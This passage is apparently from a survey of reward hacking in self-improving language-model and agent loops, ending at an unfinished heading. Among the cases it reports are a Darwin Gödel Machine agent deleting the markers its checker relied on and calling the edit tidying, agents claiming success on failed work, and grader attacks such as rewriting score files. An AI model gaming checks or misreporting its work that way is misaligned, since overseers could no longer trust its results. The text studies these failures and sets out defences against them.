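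Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder. Graded against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from the first round scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions. Vaguer questions would also lower the score. The base model, which had not trained on any of these questions, scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the three sets. With 200 questions in each set, those differences could be due to chance.

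Wrong labels only partly explain why training eventually failed. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model less varied and amplifies its biases. Keeping the two roles in separate models helped. When one model filled both, performance declined from the second round onwards, and label accuracy fell to 33% by the third.

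### Longer questions that look harder

Several of R-Zero's creators later examined how its questions changed over a longer run. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, scored the questions' diversity by the variety of two-word sequences in them. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose again, but the questions also became far longer. A long text contains more different word pairs than a short one, so the recovery is weak evidence that the questions covered a wider range.

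Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions, and measured how often an untrained Qwen model got them wrong. This share rose during training. They attribute the rise to longer questions, not to any need for deeper reasoning, and call it reward hacking. Longer questions can raise the Challenger's reward in two ways. Extra detail gives the Solver more to misread, which can bring p closer to one half, and it makes near-copies look less alike, which reduces the repetition penalty. But length and difficulty rose together, and there was no controlled comparison to separate them, so length may not account for all of the added difficulty. In the same study, a version of the loop that showed the Challenger a few human-written examples also produced harder questions over time, but the questions did not get longer.

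Self-improvement loops produce a narrow range of tasks partly because models already tend to write similar tasks before the loop begins. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 tasks each, without giving examples. By a standard measure of variety, DeepSeek-V4's tasks amounted to about 12 distinct kinds and GPT-5.5's to about 11, while only 175 tasks from an existing collection amounted to 20. R-Zero's repetition penalty does little to correct this tendency because it compares questions only within a batch. A Challenger can return to the same few themes in every batch as long as it words the questions differently.

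### Absolute Zero and answers fixed by execution

Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, avoids voting by limiting tasks to ones that Python can check. As Yu, Liang and colleagues describe it, the Solver gets a reward of 1 only when running the code confirms its answer. The Challenger gets 1 − q, where q is the Solver's success rate on the task, or 0 if the Solver never succeeds.

Suppose the task is to predict what a program prints. Running a deterministic program gives one correct answer, so a wrong answer earns nothing however many samples agree on it. This grounds the answers externally, but the model still chooses the tasks. It could write a program that multiplies two eight-digit numbers, adds up the digits of the product and repeats this 20 times. If the Solver predicts the output correctly one time in ten, the Challenger earns 0.9. The Challenger earns only 0.5 for a program that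 illustrates a useful algorithm and that the Solver predicts correctly half the time. Training then favors tedious arithmetic, even though every label is correct.

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero raised the two Qwen models to 46.4 and 52.7 on the mathematics benchmarks, somewhat less than R-Zero did, even though Absolute Zero's answers are more reliable. R-Zero practises mathematics and Absolute Zero practises programming, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of correct answers. The Challenger's reward also affects performance. When *SPICE* (2025) tested both rewards in the same loop, the overall score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward and 43.6 with R-Zero's.

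Execution has also worked on real software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model planted bugs in existing programs and learned to repair them, with tests deciding whether each repair worked. It improved throughout training on two benchmarks of real software problems. Without detailed instructions, however, it tended to plant trivial one-line bugs, which taught it little. Removing the Solver's success rate from the Challenger's reward, so that any bug that passed the consistency checks earned the full amount, made almost no difference, perhaps because a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. If the same is true elsewhere, developers could drop a part of the reward that is easy to exploit and lose little, although R-Zero's smaller Qwen model did benefit from training the Challenger.

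A question can be poor even when a program determines its answer. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions about videos. It takes the answers from a program's record of events, but the Challenger words the questions freely, so they can be ambiguous or give the answer away. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that small models occasionally write tasks that pass every automatic check but train the Solver poorly.

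### Hints in place of an answer key

Neither execution nor voting works for open-ended requests, such as writing a short story. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) gives each of the Solver's responses a quality score and rewards the Challenger when the average score is low. A meaningless request would also lead to low scores, so the method relies on a KL penalty to keep the requests readable. The scores can also be wrong. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 preferred the right response 54% of the time, or 75% with a written list of criteria.

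*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. Its Challenger, called the Proposer, writes a request and a short hint on how to handle it. The Solver responds once without the hint and once with it. DPO then trains the Solver to prefer the hinted response, so that it learns to write such responses without a hint. The loop relies on the assumption that hints make responses better, since it has no answer key.

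The Proposer's reward, δ, measures how much less likely the hint makes the Solver's unaided response:

δ = average over the response's tokens of [log π(token | request) − log π(token | request, hint)]

The pairs used for training had an average δ of about 0.05, meaning the hint made each token roughly 5% less likely. The researchers argue that a large δ means the request is hard and the hint supplies something the Solver lacks, but δ also rises when the hint changes the response without improving it. The hint "answer in French" would make nearly every word of an English response unlikely, so it would receive a very high reward.

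G-Zero has several defenses against such hints. The Proposer loses reward for repeating itself and for writing hints of more than 200 characters; a 500-character hint loses 0.09, more than a typical δ. The loop also discards hinted responses that are highly repetitive or more than 2.5 times as long as the unaided ones, and it trains the Solver only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. This last step would exclude the French hint if such hints were rare, but if the Proposer learned to write mostly disruptive hints, the lower half would contain them too.

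One round of training on the lower half raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average over seven measures by 1.0 point, compared with 0.1 for one round on the upper half, which contains the kind of pairs that earn the Proposer the most reward. The difference is small, but it suggests that a high δ is a poor guide to what helps the Solver. δ also rose from the first round to the second, which the researchers take as a sign that the Proposer was finding deeper hints for a stronger Solver, but hints that were merely more disruptive would also have raised δ.

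Huang, Liu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the loop comes close to the best policy at some point in training. The error grows with the harm done by wrongly ordered pairs. The theorem assumes a limit on that harm, so it cannot show that hinted responses are better.

The strongest evidence against hacking comes from tests with a fixed standard that the loop did not train on. After two rounds, the Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. Its average on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions, rose from 52.8% to 54.0%. The researchers designed the method for open-ended requests, but the results there were less consistent. With a larger Qwen model as the judge, the trained Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 8.9% to 8.5%, while a Llama model's rose from 24.1% to 27.9%.

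### A judge that trains with the loop

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, kept a judge but trained it along with the Challenger and the Solver. The judge is a reward model that scores each response from 0 to 1. High scores earn the Solver more and the Challenger less. A fixed judge cannot reward improvements that it fails to notice, and one that trained on its own verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge on pairs of responses that they rank by how the loop produced them:

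- The Solver's response ranks above the Challenger's response to the same task, because only the Solver trains to respond well.
- A response assembled from the Solver's answers to smaller subtasks ranks above the Solver's direct response.

The judge's scores do not enter these rankings directly, but they affect the first kind of pair. If the Solver has learned to exploit the judge, the judge then learns to rank responses with the exploit above the Challenger's responses without it.

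To check the rankings, Chu and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which response in each pair was better. It preferred the Solver's response to the Challenger's, as the ranking did, in 87.9% of pairs in the first round and about 66% later. The researchers attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both models do badly, but a Solver that had begun to exploit the judge could cause a similar decline. For responses assembled from subtasks, agreement with the ranking was 21.1% in the first round, passed 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70% to 80%. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, so in the first round only about 55% of its labels matched Opus's choices, barely better than chance.

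With Qwen3-4B-Base, the Solver's average still rose over ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same experiments. With the judge frozen, J-Zero reached 52.7 and 16.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on training the judge. The judge was an existing reward model, so despite the "zero data" in the paper's title, the loop starts with outside information about quality that R-Zero and G-Zero do not have.

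Chu and colleagues also tested whether the judge became easier to mislead. RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, includes hard pairs in which the better response is plain and the worse one is elaborate. The judge's accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the ten rounds, which is good evidence that it did not simply learn to reward polish. But the pairs in RM-Bench are fixed, so they don't include new responses that the policy produces during training. The judge that accepted "{" had also become more accurate on ordinary responses before its policy learned to exploit that weakness.

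Other language models scored the open-ended tests, so those gains may partly reflect a style that such models rate highly. They were also much smaller outside the Qwen family. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 1.9 points on tests with checkable answers and by less than half a point on open-ended ones.

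## Agents that assess or alter their own evaluation

A model that only answers questions can raise its reward only through the text it submits. An agent, which is a language model that can also use tools to run commands or edit files, for example, has two more ways to raise its reward. It can declare its own work finished, which some loops accept, and it may be able to change the files or logs that a program uses to compute its score.

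Neither route requires training the model. A loop can keep the model fixed while the agent improves something else, such as a website or its own code. If the loop keeps whatever scores well, scoring errors build up in the website or code much as they do in a trained policy.

### Activity mistaken for progress

Some agent platforms let users state a goal and have a second, smaller model check at every turn whether the agent has reached it. The second model generally sees only the conversation, so if the agent writes that sales have gone up, the second model can judge whether the claim is plausible but cannot look up the sales figures. Park and Choi (2026) measured the effect of this limitation in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*

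Their agent edited a small website to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle, it made a change and explained it, and an evaluator accepted or rejected the change. Accepted changes went live. After a rejection, the site went back to its last accepted version and the agent received the reason. The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same, while the researchers compared three evaluators:

- Self-assessment accepted any change that the agent made and explained.
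- A judge, a stronger model than the agent, read the complete files, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can make a page heavier and put visitors off.
- An outside check accepted a change only if the number of sign-ups rose.

The sign-ups came from a simulator on a separate network that the agent could not reach. The simulator based the likelihood of a sign-up on four features of the site: whether it had a clear call to action, the page size, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. It used the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so any change in the count reflected a change to the site. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The site started at about 33 sign-ups.

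| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 3.0 | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 2.7 | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes left sign-ups the same or lower. Its claims therefore could not be used to separate good changes from bad ones. In the first run with self-assessment, three real improvements raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added testimonials and similar features, which are often recommended for such pages, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the loop had recorded six improvements.

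The judge rejected half of the changes, but four of the nine it accepted had lowered sign-ups. It approved a restyled opening section that made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. Its reasons were sensible, but nothing it read could show how these particular visitors would respond. It accepted helpful changes more often than unhelpful ones, but with only 18 decisions that difference could be due to chance.

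Park and Choi then gave the agent a task for which the judge had all the evidence it needed. The site had to meet five listed requirements, such as having exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no unhelpful changes on this task, but half of the changes that self-assessment accepted still added nothing. The judge's earlier mistakes therefore came largely from missing evidence, which a more capable judge reading the same files would also have lacked.

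Other studies give mixed evidence on whether language-model judges can detect reward hacking and false claims of success. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, a benchmark on which a language-model judge was highly effective at spotting reward hacking in code. They also cite Advani's study of agents that claimed success when they had failed, on tasks whose outcome a program could check. No combination of five judges and five prompts detected these cases reliably. A judge reading an agent's account may therefore miss a failure that a program could detect.

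### What the outside check changed

The outside check kept harmful changes from going live but did not lead the agent to propose better ones. The share of unhelpful proposals was 56% under all three evaluators. Park and Choi confirmed this by repeating the runs and telling the agent only whether the check had accepted the change, not how many sign-ups there had been. The final count averaged 110.0, close to the original 113.0.

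Some of these results follow from the rules of the experiment. A check that accepts only increases can never accept a decrease, so its error rate had to be zero and its final count had to equal its highest. The informative figures are the error rates of the other two evaluators, though their size depends on how the researchers set up the simulated visitors. Three runs per evaluator are also too few to compare the final counts precisely. Park and Choi changed their definition of an error as well. They had originally planned to count only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition no evaluator made any errors, because every unhelpful change they accepted had done harm. The wider definition is more sensible, since a harmful change is worse than one with no effect.

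The outside check was also flawed, because it used sign-ups as a proxy for the customers a business wants. When the agent removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address, the simulator counted more sign-ups and the change passed the check. The judge rejected the same kind of change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might well have preferred that decision. The check was still externally grounded, because the agent could not influence how the simulator counted.

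Accepting only increases in real sign-ups would also reject some true improvements, because sign-ups vary by chance and respond slowly, and it would rule out any change that has to make things worse before they get better.

Park and Choi built the experiment after watching a similar loop run a real web service for about six weeks. The loop judged each cycle by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the problem, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The agent identified this stagnation, but the loop counted that observation as new analysis and accepted the cycle. After a separate process began checking the external figures, the next cycles shifted from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case without a comparison, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't prove the cause.

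### When admitting failure costs reward

The agent in these experiments did not train on its own verdicts. If it had, it would have learned to avoid admitting failure, which is worse than complacency. Suppose a developer uses GRPO and rewards each attempt that the agent declares successful with 1. If the agent declares success on seven of eight attempts at a task and admits failure on the other, the attempt with the admission gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Training then makes admissions of failure rarer, whether or not the work improves.

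OpenAI's system card for its November 2026 models, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles" in accounts of their work than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A reward of this kind may not be the cause, but an evaluator that relies on the agent's account would miss those obstacles either way.

An agent can also misjudge its work without leaving anything out. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Instructions to be honest would not have helped, because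 the agent had not recognised its mistake. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but an employee who submitted the same work would have had every task sent back. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests in which none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

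### An agent that rewrites its own code

An agent's performance depends partly on the program around the model, which supplies tools and instructions and sets the number of attempts. An agent that can write software can also rewrite this program. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with a test score.

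The system starts with one simple agent, built around a fixed language model, and keeps an archive of versions. In each iteration, it picks a version from the archive, favoring those that score well and have produced few new versions. That version reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agent cannot change the rules for picking and keeping versions.

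After 80 iterations in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, the best versions scored far higher than the original on SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
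| 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| All Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, run with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The Polyglot results show how selection inflates a score. The gain was 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 16.5 on the full set. The original agent scored almost the same on both, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. A search that keeps the best of many versions also keeps some that were lucky on those tasks or suit them especially well.

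Most of the improvement was nevertheless real, because it carried over to tests and models that the search had not used. The changes were also ones a human engineer might make. One version gained a tool that edits a single passage of a file, replacing one that could only overwrite the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. The agent thus came to judge its own work, but the benchmark's tests still measured whether that helped.

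The archive allowed temporary setbacks, unlike the strict check on the website. Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but later versions in that lineage overtook every earlier one. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder and the results were worse. A search can therefore use an outside score as a guide without rejecting every change that lowers it.

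### A perfect score from missing records

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code wrote special markers into its records whenever the agent really used a tool. A separate program searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn 2 points per task, one for not imitating tool calls and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

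In a run of 150 iterations, one version reached an average score of 1.67 by honest means. Its predecessors had improved the records of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting imitated tool calls from the model's text. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the checking program looked for, even though the instructions forbade changing them. The model could still make up results, but the program counted the absence of markers as success.

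The edit looked like routine tidying because it replaced the markers with a more structured log, and a code comment described it that way. A reviewer who saw only the edit could easily have approved it. The search can also spread the exploit, because a version with a false perfect score is more likely to become a parent, and its descendants inherit code that lacks the markers.

The agent could not see the checking program while it edited its own code. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent without this precaution. Hiding the program could not prevent the exploit, though, because the program relied on records that the agent's code produced and treated a missing record as a clean one. In a more robust design, the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent runs) would keep its own log of tool use. The checker could then reject any result the model reports that has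 no matching entry in that log.

### Later systems and the boundary around the scorer

Later systems search differently and let agents edit more. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of each clade, meaning a version together with its descendants. This helps it find versions that score poorly but lead to good ones. It does not protect against an inherited exploit, because the exploit would raise the descendants' scores too. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. If one of those tools also kept the records used for scoring, the agent could disable the check during the task.

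Hyperagents, described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), also makes its self-modification procedure editable. Zhang and colleagues had suggested a step in this direction by letting the agent rewrite the rules for picking and keeping versions. Those rules determine how much a score counts, so an agent that controls them could favor its own descendants without changing any score. A developer who makes them editable needs another fixed standard for judging whether the search is still making progress.

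One safeguard is to lock the evaluator so that the agent cannot edit it. According to Park and Choi, the benchmark RewardHackingAgents tests this defense with agents that build machine-learning models and may tamper with the calculation of their scores or leak test data into training. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, a part of the system that cannot be modified and that can evaluate the rest and halt it. In their own example, the agent got a perfect score from a checker it had neither seen nor edited, which shows that such a part also needs evidence the agent cannot alter.

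## Held-out tests

A developer can catch reward hacking with a held-out test, a set of tasks with trusted answers that the loop never uses for training. Zhou used a hidden answer key this way and found that accuracy stayed flat while a judge's approval rose. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors, so developers need some outside answers.

### What the test needs

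| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Trusted answers | Mistakes that fool the judge also pass the test |
| No use as a reward | The policy learns whatever raises the test score |
| Hidden from the policy and the judge | The policy recalls the answers, or the judge is reliable only on these tasks |
| Tasks like those the model will face in use | The policy cheats on kinds of task that the test leaves out |
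| A store that the agent can neither read nor write | The agent copies the answers or edits its score |

If a developer fine-tunes the judge on the held-out tasks and their answers, the judge grades those tasks almost perfectly. The proxy reward and the true accuracy then agree on the held-out test, even if the judge still accepts many wrong answers on other tasks.

In programming, the trusted answers are usually extra test cases, which can miss errors. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking by coding agents, found that no outright hack passed all the extra test cases on unambiguous problems. Programs that relied on heuristics were harder to catch this way, and the tests did not cover every behavior. Some agents also cheated and still failed the visible tests, so a developer who inspects only successful programs will miss those attempts.

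### When to stop training

The usual procedure compares the verifier's acceptance rate with the true accuracy throughout training:

1. Before training, the developer measures both rates on the starting policy's responses to the held-out tasks. The difference is the starting gap.
2. The developer decides how often to repeat the measurement and how far the gap may grow.
3. At each check, the developer saves the model and plots both rates.
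4. If the gap has grown beyond the limit, the developer stops training and returns to the last checkpoint within it.

Both rates should come from the same responses. The reward on the training tasks is a poor substitute because a model can also improve on those tasks by practising them.

The limit applies to the gap's growth because its size can be misleading. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give medical advice, with GPT-4o-mini marking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark responses to a separate set of medical questions. This stronger judge stood in for trusted answers and cost 20 times as much per token. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points.

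A stricter judge could explain a constant gap of 29 points, but not one score falling while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's own errors might have changed along with the policy, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited, and found signs that the policy was relying on templates.

Training reward alone does not reveal reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four main runs, but in two of them a stronger panel's score had peaked much earlier. How often to run held-out tests depends on how quickly a policy finds an exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in a judge, so testing every 20 or 25 steps would usually have caught the change early.

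The gap can also grow while accuracy is still improving, if the proxy reward improves faster. Stopping at that point gives up some real progress. A developer who trusts the test can wait until accuracy falls, but one who suspects the test misses some kinds of error has reason to stop sooner.

### What early stopping saves

Early stopping can preserve most of the gains from training on a flawed reward. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170, with their true answers and used them to choose when to stop training on majority votes. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every set, so it was close to its best on the other test sets at the chosen stopping point.

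Stopping training early can help more than repairing the reward. Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the criteria at each training step so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, this repair raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, a gain of 7 points. But the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have gained about 17 points. The best run with the repair peaked only slightly higher, at 69.8%. Both peaks are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of about 30 noisy scores.

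Early stopping cannot add anything the model did not learn from the reward. The DAPO run's best checkpoint still performed well below a model trained on true answers. The saved model also keeps any bad habits it learned before the peak, and further training on the same reward will probably lead to the same exploit. If the reward is harmful from the start, the best checkpoint is the untrained model.

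### How many labelled tasks

A small test gives a noisy estimate. If the true accuracy is a and the test has n tasks, with one response to each, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

With 400 tasks and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually be within 5 points of the true one. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 tasks.

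The gap is often easier to measure because only the verifier's mistakes contribute to it. If the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of 400 responses and makes no other mistakes, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap's growth between two checkpoints is about 2.1 points if the errors in the two gap estimates are independent.

A limit of two standard errors, or about 4 points, would cause many false alarms. Even if the gap never grew, each check would have about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, and 20 independent checks would have a 37% chance of at least one alarm. With a limit of three standard errors, or about 6 points, that chance falls to about 3%. Another option is to keep the lower limit and confirm each alarm on fresh tasks before stopping.

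Rare exploits take larger samples to detect. If the verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers, the probability that it rejects all of 300 wrong answers is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is 1%. A developer who finds no false positives in 300 wrong answers can rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A policy that is right 80% of the time has to answer about 1,500 tasks to produce 300 wrong answers. The result also holds only for the current policy, since training can make a rare exploit common.

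### The best of many checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. Suppose 100 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 50% and take the same 400-task test. Some will score higher than others by luck. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 2.5 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the true accuracy. A developer who reports that score would overstate the model's accuracy as about 56% instead of 50%.

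The inflation grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from 1.5 standard errors for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000. It is smaller when the checkpoints tend to get the same tasks right, as neighboring checkpoints do. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the best score among 100 checkpoints is inflated by about 2.8 points instead of 6. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks removes the inflation.

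Repeated selection makes a held-out score less reliable when each choice builds on earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on fresh data. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set and 50% on fresh data.

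Taking the best of 10,000 random classifiers would have inflated the score by only about 2 points. The rest of the inflation came from combining hundreds of small coincidences in the held-out data.

A developer does something similar by trying many training settings, keeping each change that raises the held-out score and building on it. The developer is then optimising the held-out score, which makes it a reward even though the training algorithm never uses it. An agent that rewrites its own code can do this automatically. The Darwin Gödel Machine did so, and its score rose more on the tasks that guided its search than on the full set.

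### Limiting what the test reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst reuse a held-out set safely by revealing little about it. The analyst requests a measurement, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two results differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering queries once the budget runs out.

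The guarantee also holds when the first estimate doesn't come from a training set. In a self-improvement loop, that estimate could be the proxy reward on the held-out tasks minus the starting gap. Thresholdout would then work much like the stopping rule, reporting the true accuracy only when the proxy reward has drifted away from it.

A still simpler version reports only whether the gap is over the limit, and ends at the first alarm. Over 100 checks, this allows only 101 possible records, because the first alarm either comes at one of the 100 checks or never comes. For a checkpoint chosen in advance, the chance that a 400-task score is wrong by 10 points or more is at most 0.07%. If the developer uses the record to choose the checkpoint, the choice could be any of 101 possibilities, so the chance is at most 101 times 0.07%, or about 7%. If the developer saw the exact score at every check,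 there would be so many possible records that this argument would give no useful limit on the chance of error.

In theory, the number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. The number of overfitting queries it can tolerate grows only roughly with the square of the set's size, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit as the method's main restriction. The constants are also so large that the theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out examples to guarantee 100 answers to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one such query. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and in their experiment a version with much less noise prevented overfitting with 10,000 examples.

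Most developers will have far fewer, so they also need fresh tasks. A developer with 1,200 labelled tasks could monitor training with 400, switch to another 400 when the first set has guided too many decisions, and reserve the last 400 for a final test. This final set gives an unbiased score for the final model if it is used only once. If the developer dislikes the result and tries other settings, they need a new final set, because the old one has influenced a choice.

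### A worn-out test

SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can stop being useful when a whole industry uses it. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. Companies then reported scores on it with most major model releases. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores, and it urged other developers to do the same.

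OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If no model could solve any of those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score on the full set would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

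The models could also have seen the problems during training, because the problems come from public code repositories, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the problem did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the option from the software's release notes.

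OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but later withdrew that advice. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct work, and human reviewers judged that 9.4% had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. A new benchmark therefore helps only if someone also checks that it grades answers correctly.

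### Protecting the grader

Hiding the answers is harder when the grader has to run code that an agent wrote. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) assumed in *Multi-step SWE* that this code might attack the grader. Their benchmark has 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, and in every step the agent extends its own earlier code. The grader works on a copy of the agent's files in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own file system. It rebuilds the program from the source code, so tampering with the executable has no effect. The agent's code runs under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the score file.

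The grader also chooses what to test after the agent has finished. In speed tasks, it generates new inputs and uses different ones to check correctness and measure time, so a function cannot return stored answers. Where an official test suite is public, the grader adds altered versions of its tests. If the program fails to build, or fewer tests run than expected, the step gets no credit. By contrast, the checker that the Darwin Gödel Machine exploited treated missing records as a sign that nothing was wrong.

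During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders and repaired each weakness they found.

| Attack | Result before the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process rewrote the score file | Step passed | The score travels through a channel closed to the agent |
| A fake test program reported that every test had passed | Step passed | The grader's own test program loads first |
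| The submitted code read the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the system administrator's account can read them |
| A function stored its outputs and returned them for repeated inputs | 194 times faster, compared with 38 for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

These repairs block attacks that the researchers thought of, so other weaknesses may remain. The hidden tests still revealed failures that the agents' own checks had missed. In one web page layout task, a program by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but made mistakes with one kind of element, which had two cases in the public tests and 22 in the hidden ones. The grader failed 57% of the steps that agents declared complete without mentioning shortcomings, only slightly less than the 65% for all steps.

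Multi-step SWE could also become less useful as a held-out test over time. Zeng and colleagues released it publicly and based its tasks on public projects, so they cannot rule out that models have memorised some of the material.

### Verifiers the policy never trained against

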